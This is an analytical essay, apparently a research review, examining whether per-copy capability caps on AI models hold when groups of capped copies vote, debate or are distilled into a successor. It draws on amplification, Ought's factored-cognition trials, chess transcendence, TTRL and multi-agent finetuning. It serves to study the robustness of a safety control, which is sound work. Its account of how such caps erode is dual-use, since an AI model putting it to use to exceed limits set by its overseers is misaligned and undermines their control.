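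A related objection is that many rounds of training may only make the original process faster, without raising the limit on how good its answers can get. Suppose a Go-playing network finds somewhat better moves if it runs for longer, and a second network is trained to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps and continue from there. This saves time, but if the first network would eventually have stopped improving, the second stops at the same place, and there is no outside score to push it further. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting the human think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection because he thinks people would eventually arrive at good enough answers, even if each had little time.

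This limit is very high compared with a cap on one copy's work in a day. If a successor can give within a day the answer a person would reach after fifty years of thought, it has exceeded the cap, even if later rounds bring no further improvement.

Another reason Yudkowsky's doubts offer less reassurance about caps than they seem to is that he never claims a large group of simple agents can't be intelligent. He compares such an agent to an immortal dog that has been trained to operate a computer and can run a brilliant program without understanding any of it. He objects that the members' good intentions would then have no influence on what the group does. That would defeat Christiano's purpose, but the group's answers would still be good enough to train a successor on.

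### What Ought found with people

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, set out to study this with human participants. It used the term *factored cognition* for dividing intellectual work into small pieces that can each be done without seeing the rest. Ought (2018) described two web applications for this. In Mosaic, participants answered a question by asking further questions, much like H in Christiano's scheme. In Relay, participants chose how to divide the work, so that Ought could see which strategies they devised.

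Handing over work takes longer on a real problem than in the locker problem, where one copy has to pass only a single number to the next. Everyone who takes over a real problem has to find out what has already been tried. If each person has ten minutes and the notes run to ten pages, reading them may take the whole turn.

Ought (2020) reported a more controlled experiment, which tested judging arguments rather than producing them. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built the best case for the claim, with subclaims and supporting quotations, and a second expert added quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument. Some judges rated how well the quotations supported a subclaim, and others rated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims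 were true. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed. Ought analysed 49 of these arguments.

With no argument to look at, judges did no better than chance. The arguments helped:

| What the judges saw | Accuracy | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim with quotations | 65% | 82% | 36% |
| Claim with subclaims and quotations | 69% | 91% | 42% |

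Ought's results don't establish that the extra level of subclaims made any difference, since 65% and 69% are too close to tell apart with so few arguments. Ought also chose the rules for combining the judges' ratings after seeing the data, to accept few false claims. With the median rating and a pass mark of 75%, accuracy on the same two-level arguments fell to 55%, and only 60% of the accepted claims were true. Judges disagreed so widely about the same step that the choice of rule largely determined the outcome.

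The individual mistakes are more informative than the averages. Under a middling rule, the method accepted 9 false claims. In 8 of these cases, judges overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The review called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", so the quotations supported the claim. But the reviewer meant immature adults, which was clear from remarks scattered through the full review, such as one that a character was a college graduate. No short quotation could show this. In another case, the subclaims showed that the reviewer was glad a banned film was spreading, but judges didn't notice that nothing showed he was glad about its political message in particular.

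The same rule rejected 12 true claims, half of which rested on indirect evidence. For example, a review may describe scenes over two paragraphs that together make a film sound admirable, although no single sentence reveals much about its quality. This resembles Yudkowsky's worry on a small scale, because the reader's understanding depends partly on having the whole text in mind at once. Ought thought larger arguments could handle some of these cases. To reduce the number of false claims accepted, it proposed letting the second expert add explanations to the rebuttal quotations and so point out missing evidence directly. It hadn't yet tried either idea.

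But larger arguments are more likely to be rejected by mistake. If every step must pass and judges wrongly fail one sound step in ten, a true claim with four steps passes about 66% of the time and one with twenty steps about 12% of the time. The group would need more reliable judges, or a rule that allows an occasional bad rating, before extra depth could help.

The experiment used human judges and no language models, so it provides little direct evidence about a group of AI copies. Copies of one model would probably disagree less than Ought's participants did, which would make the results less sensitive to the rule. But if the model tends not to notice when evidence is missing, its copies will have the same flaw, and asking ten of them won't help. Neither study tested the full loop on an ordinary human task. Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on problems that split perfectly, while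 Ought tested one part of it on an ordinary human task, without any training, and found that even arguments of one to five steps were hard to judge in pieces.

### What it would mean for a cap if work doesn't divide

If Yudkowsky is right that hard research doesn't divide into pieces that a copy can finish within its budget, the record of the group's work contains little that one copy couldn't have written. A student that imitates the record would learn little new, so this would be a weak route to a stronger successor. But the cap's safety would then depend on research being hard to divide, and a developer could still look for gains elsewhere, for instance by sampling many complete attempts and keeping the best.

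If a thousand copies can't get further than one on the hard problems Conjecture has in mind for its systems, there would be much less reason to build capped copies. They would be useful together only for work that comes in many separate pieces, such as checking invoices or translating manuals. That work doesn't threaten the cap, because a student model trained on ten thousand correctly checked invoices would learn only how to check invoices. The group's usefulness conflicts with the cap in research, where people want many copies because together they might do better than any one of them.

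Decomposition could also work only partly, and then the benefits and the danger may not be equal. Anyone who wants the group's verdict on a particular safety argument needs that verdict to be reliable, while a developer training a successor needs only enough good examples and can throw away the doubtful ones. In Ought's best setting, the judges accepted 11 claims, 10 of which were true, but they also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. That makes them a poor guide to whether a given claim is true, but they would still be quite useful for filtering training data, because the developer can have the copies produce more examples to make up for the rejected ones. This assumes that the result holds outside the sample on which Ought chose the setting.

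## How can a model outperform everyone whose work it was trained on?

A group of copies can produce useful training data even if it never divides up a problem. If each member answers every question alone and nobody marks the answers, a model trained on all their answers can still end up better than the best member, because members often make different mistakes. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) works out when this can happen and demonstrates it in chess. Its training data came from human players, who differ from one another far more than copies of one model do, so the result applies only partly to copies.

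### Exact imitation gives the average

The definition starts with *k* sources, which Zhang and colleagues call experts whether or not they are any good. Source *i* gives answer *y* to question *x* with probability *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*). To make a training example, somebody draws a question, picks one of the sources at random and records that source's answer. The student, written *f̂*, learns to predict the recorded answers. A reward function scores every answer, and *R*(*f*) is the average score of *f* on a set of test questions. Transcendence means that

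*R*(*f̂*) > max *R*(*f*ᵢ)

so the student's expected score is higher than that of the best single source. The rewards only measure the result. The student never sees them in training.

In the theory, the student has unlimited data and can represent any pattern of answers. Such a student fits the data best by giving each answer exactly as often as the sources do on average. Its score is then the average of their scores:

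*R*(*f̂*) = [*R*(*f*₁) + … + *R*(*f*ₖ)] / *k* ≤ max *R*(*f*ᵢ)

By Proposition 1, if three sources are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, the student is right 60% of the time. It learns their mistakes along with their correct answers and repeats both in the same proportions.

### Lowering the temperature works like a vote

A language model gives each option a probability, and the program that runs it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how strongly the program favours the likeliest options. The usual formula raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. This leaves the probabilities unchanged at τ = 1, and as τ approaches zero, the program almost always picks the likeliest option.

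Suppose two chess players, Anna and Ben, reach a position in which only move B is good. Each plays B 40% of the time, but the other 60% of the time Anna plays A and Ben plays C. A student trained on both gives B a probability of 40%, and A and C 30% each. At temperature τ = 1 it plays B no more often than they do, but at τ = 0.5 it plays B 47% of the time, at τ = 0.1 about 90%, and at τ = 0.05 about 99%. Lowering the temperature favors B because it is the only move both players sometimes play, although each plays a bad move more often. A student trained on Anna's games alone would get worse at low temperature, because it would play A almost every time.

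The student's probabilities are in effect vote shares, and a low temperature selects the answer with the most votes. According to Proposition 2, the student beats every source at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if it would beat every source by always giving its most likely answer.

The votes can all come from one source. Proposition 3 concerns a source that knows the right answer but sometimes answers at random. If it does so 80% of the time and there are ten possible answers, it is right 28% of the time and gives each wrong answer 8% of the time. A student at a low enough temperature would be right almost every time. One unreliable source can therefore be enough, as long as its errors are spread over many answers rather than concentrated on one.

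### Three chess networks

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on games from Lichess, a free chess site. They trained three transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, with 50 million parameters each. The first learned from games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The networks read each game as a string of characters and learned to predict the next character. The text included the moves and the result, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers measured each network's strength over 300 games against weakened settings of the chess program Stockfish. A network lost the game if it couldn't produce a legal move in five tries.

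At a temperature of τ = 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent normally scores about 95% of the available game points. Neither network beat its best sources at τ = 1, as Proposition 1 predicts. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its sources even at low temperature.

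The gain was concentrated in a few positions. The researchers took the network trained on the weakest players and compared its moves at τ = 0.001 with its moves at τ = 1, using Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. The lower temperature raised that chance by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. A weak player may play reasonably until one bad blunder. The vote removes that blunder if other players would have blundered differently in that position, or not at all.

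To explain why the third network failed, the researchers measured how evenly players' choices spread over the legal moves in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of games. The choices became less varied as the rating limit rose. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of 1500- and 2000-rated players. Better players' remaining weaknesses may be gaps in understanding that most of them share, and a vote can't correct those.

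This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Few positions from the middle of a game occur 100 times, so the measure covers mainly openings and endgames. None of the three networks got far beyond 1500, which may be the limit for a network of this size playing without a board. Training a larger network on the same games would help to separate the two explanations. A simulation in the same paper gives clearer support for the role of diversity. Five artificial experts sorted points into ten categories, and the student beat the best expert when the experts' errors differed enough and the temperature was low.

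Zhang and colleagues caution that they found "just denoising of errors" and no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert. But a model can exceed a cap on playing strength without new ideas. If the cap had been 1000, the first network would have exceeded it by about 500 points using only moves that weak players already make.

### What 25 votes are worth in the second round

Take the earlier voting example, in which each copy is right 60% of the time and errors are independent, but with 25 copies instead of 101. The majority is right if at least 13 copies are, which has probability

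Σ (25 choose *j*) × 0.6ʲ × 0.4²⁵⁻ʲ ≈ 0.85, with *j* running from 13 to 25.

The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. If every voter is right with the same probability above one half, and their errors are independent, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

A student trained on the 25 copies' majority answers starts the second round with about 85% accuracy. If 25 copies of this student also made independent errors, their majority would be right more than 99.99% of the time, and two rounds of training would make the model nearly perfect.

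In practice the second round gains much less, because the student's copies share its errors. The original copies disagreed partly by chance, so voting could cancel out some of their mistakes. Training then taught the student to consistently give the group's answer, and all its copies have the same weights. If it learned a wrong answer, its copies will all tend to give it, so another vote is unlikely to correct the mistake. If the copies always agree, 25 votes give the same result as one, and the score stays at 85% in the second round.

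Even the first round may fall short of 85%, because a model that averages 60% accuracy is seldom equally accurate on every question. If each copy is right 75% of the time on three-quarters of the questions and 15% of the time on the rest, its average is still 60%. But the majority gets nearly all of the easier questions right and nearly all of the harder ones wrong, so it scores about 75%. A student that learns these answers perfectly gets the same score, and so does a vote among its copies.

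Voters can make the same mistakes without talking to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that shared evidence, concepts and methods make their errors coincide. If these influences sometimes mislead most voters, the majority's accuracy levels off below certainty, however large the group. Dietrich and List (2004) modelled this in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. The weights shared by copies of one student are like the jurors' shared evidence, because no copy has other weights to draw on.

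Researchers have measured how much shared errors cost. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The standard was the majority view of 100 human annotators. Kohli converted the models' average error correlation φ into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × φ)

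With *n* = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Its majority was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time and nine independent judges were predicted to reach about 94%. At the same correlation, 25 judges would be worth 2.4 votes, and no panel, however large, would be worth more than 1/φ, or about 2.6. *Odds Law* (2026) derives the same ceiling for committees in general. The ceiling describes how much the vote share fluctuates, so it doesn't by itself determine how often a majority is right. Some of the models' errors may also be defensible readings on which the annotators disagreed.

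Forecasting shows a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice set, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. For two closely related Llama models, the figure was 97%. Copies of one student should agree even more often. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even after the researchers controlled for developer and size. If this also holds from one round to the next, a better student will make fewer errors, but all its copies will share a larger fraction of them.

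A developer can make the copies disagree again by raising the temperature. But this mostly adds random errors for the next vote to remove, so the group may perform no better than one copy at low temperature.

### Denoising, selection and generalization

Voting is only one way for a model to outperform the experts it learned from. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways, which they call skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. They tested each in a fictional world of about 25,000 people, places and things connected by 54,500 facts, so that no language model could know the facts beforehand. Artificial experts with different beliefs wrote paragraphs about this world. A language model trained on those paragraphs then had to complete sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is".

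The chess result came from denoising. The same effect appeared in an experiment on factual knowledge, where each expert knew a fixed share of the facts and held a random false belief about each of the rest. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of them, the model completed more than 80% of the sentences correctly at temperature 0, but stayed close to the experts' 20% at temperature 1. On a typical fact, about 20 experts agree on the right answer while the other 80 scatter over many wrong ones, so the right answer can get the most votes without coming near a majority.

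Real models' errors scatter much less. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

Selection can recover some of the knowledge that such a vote loses, when sources write mainly about what they know. For example, suppose a lawyer is right on 90% of legal questions and 30% of medical ones, and a doctor is the reverse. On an even mix of questions, each scores 60%, and if both answer everything, so does a student that imitates them. But if the lawyer writes 90% of the legal answers and the doctor writes 90% of the medical ones, the student scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84% at τ = 1, without any voting. Proposition 1 doesn't rule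 this out, because it assumes that all sources are equally likely to answer any given question.

For two sources *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that a student which imitates the mixture exactly can outperform both only if

E[(*r*ₐ(*x*) − *r*ᵦ(*x*)) × (*g*(*a*|*x*) − *g*(*b*|*x*))] > 0

Here *r*ₐ(*x*) is *a*'s expected score on question *x*, *g*(*a*|*x*) is the share of the training answers to *x* that come from *a*, and E is the average over test questions. The product is positive where the better source also writes more of the answers. In the lawyer and doctor example, it is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 on both kinds of question.

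To test selection, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert its own areas of strength. Although each expert knew only 1% of the facts in one version and 10% in another, the model became almost perfectly accurate with enough experts. The model did better when the experts kept more strictly to what they knew. At the strictest setting, a standard that human writers and language models often don't meet, an expert's chance of writing down a fact equalled its chance of being right about it.

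Generalization means answering questions that no single source can answer. For example, one expert may know who wrote a film and another may know what prize that writer won, but neither can say what prize the film's writer won. The researchers trained a billion-parameter model on the individual facts and on 80,000 two-step answers that some expert could give alone. They then asked it two-step questions that needed facts from different experts.

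| Method | Two-step questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Guessing the commonest answer of the right type | 20% |
| Standard training | 34% |
| Single facts reworded in varied ways | 37% |
| Writing down the intermediate step first | over 60% |

The standard model had learned nearly all the single facts but struggled to combine them. Abreu and colleagues argue that, in theory, it should learn to do so, because chaining facts can be simpler than memorising every two-step answer. By their count, chaining needs a table of about 54,500 facts, while memorising needs 80,000 entries. A learner that prefers the simpler method should therefore chain, unless chaining itself adds a lot of complexity. The model still got about two-thirds of the questions wrong, so actual training seems to follow the theory only loosely. Writing down the intermediate step helps because each step is then a fact that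 some expert had stated, which turns generalisation into selection.

### Which of these work with copies of one model?

Identical copies with identical instructions differ only by chance, so combining their outputs does little beyond denoising, which means cancelling random errors. When the answer is a single word or a chess move, even this may not require a vote or a student model, because lowering the temperature of one copy gives the answer that a very large vote would give. A cap measured at τ = 1 would then understate what one copy can do.

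With longer answers, voting can do more than lowering the temperature. Suppose a copy starts a problem with algebra 40% of the time, which leads to answer X, and with geometry or trial and error 30% of the time each, which both lead to Y. At low temperature, the copy always starts with algebra and answers X. But when many attempts are sampled at these rates, 60% end in Y, so a vote of 25 attempts chooses Y about 85% of the time. If Y is right, a student trained on the voted answers gains accuracy that the original copy could not have reached at any temperature.

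Selection requires copies that know different things, and a developer can give them different knowledge without changing their weights. A thousand copies could each spend a month on a different piece of software and write down what they learned. Each would stay under its cap, but a student trained on all their notes could start work knowing a thousand systems, which is more than any single copy could read about in that month. Assigning roles helps less, because telling one copy to act as a lawyer and another as a doctor adds no facts to either. It may still bring out knowledge that the model doesn't use by default, and the student could learn to use that knowledge unprompted.

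A developer can also give copies different training. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, trained six versions of one model for different fields, then distilled them into a single student of the original size. Across the six fields, the starting model averaged 70.10 points and the student averaged 73.57. The specialists, each tested in its own field, averaged 73.67. The student therefore kept 97% of the specialists' average gain, and in perception it scored 62.9 to the perception specialist's 61.6. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) reports a merged student that outperformed all its specialist teachers.

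A student model can achieve transcendence by matching every specialist in its own field if each specialist is weaker in the others' fields, as the five in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) were. Such a student would exceed a cap on how many subjects one copy can master. But it may never exceed the specialists' level in any one subject, so a cap on depth set at that level could still hold.

The form of the training data mattered a lot in Liang and colleagues' test. Their student wrote its own answers, and the specialists supplied their probabilities for each next word, which normally requires access to the specialists' weights. Training on the specialists' correct written answers instead recovered only 10.7% of the gain, though Liang and colleagues note that written answers work much better when the specialists have stayed close to the original model. If copies have moved far from the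 original, an outsider with only their text might therefore learn much less from them than their developer could.

By generalizing, the student can combine what differently informed copies have found. Identical copies already have the same facts in their weights, so their record can add only the combinations of those facts that they work out at length. The student may learn to make these combinations more quickly. But the gap between 34% and more than 60% in the two-step test suggests that it would often still have to write out the steps, and a cap with a tight enough budget might not leave room for them.

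Abreu and colleagues leave out what they call skill discovery. Their experts' true beliefs were all existing facts of the invented world, and nobody in it could run an experiment. A capped copy that can run one may discover something no other copy knows. If it writes the result down, a student can learn it by selection, as it learns any other fact that only one source had.

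## What happens when groups of language models are distilled into one model?

The chess networks in *Transcendence* learned from thousands of different people. Other researchers have used groups of language models as teachers, usually copies of one model that vote or debate. In some experiments, a strong group teaches a weaker student. These experiments show that a group's work can transfer to one model, but a single teacher might have helped just as much, because even one copy of the teacher is far better than the student. In same-size experiments, the student has the same size and origin as the copies that teach it, and is often the model they were copied from. If that student does better than one copy on the same budget, a per-copy cap has eroded. *Deep Research*, a survey of AI research assistants (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), also distinguishes the two kinds of training, calling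 them "strong-to-weak distillation" and "iterative self-evolving".

### A strong group teaches a weaker model

Most of the 120 experiments that Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentArk* have a strong teacher. In the main tests, five copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, taught students with 0.6 to 8 billion. The training data came from debates:

1. Each copy answers a question alone and writes out its reasoning.
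2. The copies read one another's reasoning, look for mistakes and revise their own answers. A debate has up to three rounds, including the first.
3. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, compares the final answers with the known solution and discards the wrong ones.
4. From the rest, the program favours reasoning in which a copy made a mistake and corrected it after criticism.

This produced about 2 million pieces of reasoning on 342,000 questions. Luo and colleagues compared three ways of training on them. Plain imitation trains the student to reproduce the reasoning and the answer. Data augmentation gives it up to three correct solutions per question, each taking a different approach. Process-aware distillation first trains a separate model to score individual reasoning steps by how well they fit the debate's consensus, then rewards the student for steps that score well.

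On average, the students improved by 4.8% over their starting points and ended slightly below a full debate group. That group was presumably made up of student models, because the smallest student never scored above 54% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, while a single untrained Qwen3-8B scores 88%. The scores below are GSM8K scores for students trained on debates about the same kind of problem.

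| Student | Before | Plain imitation | Data augmentation | Process-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 88.2% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 89.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 75.3% | 75.8% | 77.8% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1% | 69.7% | 70.8% | 70.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 51.1% | 63.2% | 66.3% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 41.9% | 39.0% | 48.7% | 42.8% |

Only process-aware distillation helped all five students. Gemma-7B gained by far the most, and it gained nearly as much (to 65.7%) with copies of the much smaller Qwen3-8B as teachers. The students seem to have benefited mainly from having a better teacher, but Luo and colleagues did not report how much they would have learned from a single copy of Qwen3-32B. In a related comparison, a student trained on its own outputs gained 0.99% on GSM8K, about three-fifths of the 1.62% gained through process-aware distillation.

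The gains were smaller outside the training domain, averaging 1–3% compared with 4–6% inside it. A student trained on mathematics improved less on medical exam questions, which depend more on knowing facts. Including the reasoning in the training data was also important. When Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on GSM8K's correct answers without any reasoning, its score fell from 88.2% to 81.4%.

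Larger groups helped only students that were large enough. Qwen3-8B improved slightly when the group grew from five debating copies to 10, and by even less when it grew to 20. The 0.6B student gained nothing from the extra copies and sometimes got worse. Luo and colleagues suggest that it couldn't absorb the longer and more varied reasoning. They also conclude that a larger scoring model helps even small students, but their results don't support this on GSM8K, where the 0.6B student averaged 42.63% with either a 0.6B or an 8B scorer.

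Chain-of-Agents, a 2025 project by Weizhen Li and colleagues, combines distillation of multi-agent work with reinforcement learning on whole tasks. Luo and colleagues count it among the methods that teach a student more than final answers, but object that these methods often rely on a team structure designed for one task or on rewards from one environment. The reinforcement learning also makes it harder to tell what the team contributed, because the student can improve through its own trial and error. Separating the two effects would require the student's scores from before and after reinforcement learning, and a student no larger than the team's members.

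### Copies teach a model of their own size

*AgentArk* also includes a test in which five copies of Qwen3-8B taught a single Qwen3-8B model. The student barely improved. Process-aware distillation raised its GSM8K score from 88.17% to at most 88.48%, or about four more correct answers out of 1,319. The other two methods lowered the score with all four training sets. The score on the medical questions had much more room to improve, but it rose from 59.65% to at most 59.81%.

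Taken alone, this evidence suggests that a cap would be fairly safe, but GSM8K is an easy test for Qwen3-8B. Copies that already get most questions right have little to correct in one another, so the group may hardly have been better than one copy. On the medical questions, the copies may all have lacked the same facts. The group also had unusual help, because a much larger model checked every answer against the known solution.

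Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, worked without known solutions. They took 500 questions from each of three tests and had three copies of a model debate each question for two rounds. The majority answer after the debate became the label, right or wrong, and the program kept the copies' responses that agreed with it. In the simplest version, one model trains on these responses and then answers 500 new questions alone. The paper's headline results come from a more elaborate version, in which several differently trained copies debate again at test time, so they describe a group and can't show whether one copy has got better. The simple version can. On the grade-school problems it did as follows:

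| Model | One copy | Vote of three | Debate of three | One copy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.6% | 81.2% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Phi-3 (4B) | 81.2% | 81.8% | 84.4% | 83.6% |
| Mistral (7B) | 35.6% | 41.8% | 52.6% | 51.2% |
| LLaMA-3 (8B) | 75.0% | 76.4% | 78.4% | 81.6% |

Across the four models and three tests (the other two were arithmetic and competition mathematics), the trained copy beat the untrained one in 11 of 12 cases. It beat the three-way vote in 8 cases, including every test for Phi-3 and Mistral but none for GPT-3.5. It beat the debate it was trained on only once.

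Many of these differences are too small to trust, since the scores typically have standard errors of one to two points, but Mistral's improvement on the grade-school problems is much larger. One copy went from 35.6% to 51.2% on questions it had never seen, which is more than 90% of the way to the debate's score. If Mistral had been capped at 45% on this test, which is above both a single copy and the vote, training on 500 unmarked questions would have been enough to exceed the cap. This doesn't always work. GPT-3.5's debates raised the competition score by almost nine points, but the trained copy kept only about two of them.

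The trained copies also formed better groups. When Subramaniam and colleagues had three copies of the trained model debate, they outscored the untrained group in 11 of 12 cases, though often by less than a point or two. A second round of training depends on this improvement. But when they trained Phi-3 and Mistral for more rounds, scores stopped rising after the first round and then fell, as the models came to give much the same responses every time.

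Subramaniam and colleagues' remedy was to keep the copies different. Three copies each trained only on their own successful first answers, and three more trained as critics, partly on cases where a wrong first answer had become right by the end of the debate. On competition mathematics, a group of such copies of Phi-3 improved from 58.8% after one round to 66.0% after five, and Mistral's group improved from 22.5% to 28.2%. The researchers don't give scores for the specialised copies by themselves. They mention that the whole debate could be distilled into a single model that would take less compute to run, but they didn't try it. That would have been the most interesting experiment for the question of a cap, because it would have trained one copy on the output of the better group.

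### Training on the vote as it improves

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) obtained much larger gains in *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning). The method needs a set of questions but no answers. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most frequent answer becomes the label. The program then rewards 32 of the attempts, with 1 for an answer that matches the label and 0 for one that doesn't, and adjusts the weights to make the attempts that scored 1 more likely. The next pass repeats the vote with the adjusted model. The student is the same network as the copies that taught it, so they have the same size and origin.

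The average score of a single answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a hard competition for school students, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a broader set of competition problems. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

The trained model also scored above *S*, the collective's score, which here is the score of the original model's vote. In Zuo and colleagues' comparison, a single answer from the trained model scored higher on average than the original model's 64-answer vote on every benchmark. For a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters, on another set of competition problems, the trained model's average was more than 20 points above the original model's 16-answer vote.

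A student that only copied the original vote could not have done this. Part of the explanation is that the vote's score rose during training along with the score of a single answer, so later labels were better than earlier ones. Copies of a finished student may share its errors, and training on their joint output may then add little, but this model learned in small steps while its copies still disagreed.

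Zuo and colleagues also found that many rewards are correct even when the label is wrong. Suppose that 11 of 64 answers agree on a wrong number, 3 are right, and the other 50 are scattered over other wrong numbers. The vote picks the wrong number, but the 50 scattered answers still correctly get zero, so 78% of the rewards are correct. On AIME 2024, the vote initially found the right answer only 37% of the time, while 92% of the rewards were correct. These correct rewards are less helpful than they sound, because in this example the program reinforces only the 11 wrong answers. If the model later solves such a question, it has probably learned something useful from questions where the vote was right.

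The size of the gains calls for caution because the model trained on the test's own questions, although without their answers. Training on one benchmark also improved scores on the others, so the model did learn something more general, but Zuo and colleagues compare those scores with a single answer from the original model, not with a vote among its answers. The evidence that a trained model can exceed the vote on new questions comes from Subramaniam and colleagues, whose vote had only three members.

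Some of the improvement may also come from an ability the model already had but seldom showed. Before training, the 1.5B model's answers to the easiest MATH-500 problems averaged 2,339 tokens (words or pieces of words), near the limit of 3,072. After training they averaged 624, and accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%. The original model probably rambled until it hit the limit on problems it could have solved. On the hardest problems, where rambling explains less of the gain, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 39.2%.

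But models that had already had long and expensive training improved too. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which its developers had trained to reason at length, went from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024, a gain of about five of the competition's 30 problems. Mistral-Nemo solved almost none of the problems at the start and none at the end, because the vote can only pick a correct answer if the model produces some.

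Later researchers have mostly kept the same-size design and changed how the model learns from its own answers. *Learning on the Job* (2025) first trains a model on practice tasks chosen for their relevance to the test. For Qwen3-8B, adding a voting stage after this practice gave the best results on all the mathematics benchmarks, so voting still helped a model that had just improved by other means. In 2026, *TTVS* kept the plain majority vote as its reward, while *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticised it for discarding every answer except the winner, including correct answers that few attempts reached. Training can also make a common wrong answer even more common. To address this, *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks the vote with outside tools, and *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction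 Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) monitors each problem separately.

In the same-size studies, gains therefore range from almost none to very large. They are largest where single attempts are erratic but a vote or debate often finds the right answer, and small where the copies already agree or none of them knows enough. This kind of training most easily weakens a cap on a model that reasons well but unreliably.

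### When one copy gets the group's token budget

A vote of 64 uses 64 times as many answers as a single copy, so the group may owe its advantage to the extra computation and nothing to the fact that it is a group. Tran and Kiela (2026) tested this in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, a paper from April. Their questions require several linked facts, such as the birthplace of the director of a film that won a certain prize. One copy could spend the whole budget of thinking tokens on a question, or a group could divide the same budget among its members. In the sequential group, a planner splits the question into steps, one worker after another takes a step and passes on a message, and a final copy puts the answer together. In the debate, two copies answer and criticise each other. These are the average scores over four models and two sets of questions:

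| Thinking tokens in total | One copy | Sequential group | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The groups did better than a single copy only when limited to 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. At higher limits, a single copy was the best system or statistically tied with the best for each model and set of questions. It also tended to use fewer tokens. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash typically used fewer than 300 when working alone and about twice as many in the sequential group.

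Tran and Kiela support the result with an argument from information theory. Let *C* be everything a single copy can see, *M* the messages that a group makes from it, and *Y* the correct answer. Because the messages come from *C* alone, they can't contain more information about the answer than *C* does:

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

A worker who reads ten pages and passes on half a page may leave out a sentence that the next worker needs. The best possible reader of *C* can therefore do at least as well as the best possible reader of *M*.

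This argument assumes ideal readers, but real models are limited by computation as well as information. A Go board contains all the information about the best move, yet AlphaGo Zero played much better when it searched before moving. In many groups, including the debate, the members see the original question as well as each other's messages. The inequality explains why a badly designed division of labour can do harm, but it doesn't imply that extra computation is useless.

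Tran and Kiela also looked for conditions under which a group does better. They replaced part of the input text with random tokens. The single copy was ahead when 30% was replaced, but the sequential group was clearly better at 70%, perhaps because working in steps helped filter out the random tokens. Replacing 70% of the text with a mask symbol also favoured the group, but adding irrelevant sentences did not. The experiments cover only text questions without tools, so they provide little evidence about teams that write software or run experiments.

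For a per-copy cap, the equal budget matters more than the ranking, because the cap limits each copy's computation but not the group's. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, the relevant comparison is between one copy at 1,000 tokens and a group that spends 10,000 or more. In the table, the debate gains only 0.2 points from the larger budget, so the premise that a collective beats one copy barely holds on these questions, even with ten times the budget. The reason seems to be missing knowledge, which more thinking can't supply. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 714 of 1,175 questions wrong both alone and in the sequential group, and the correct answer appeared anywhere in its reasoning in only about 3% of those cases.

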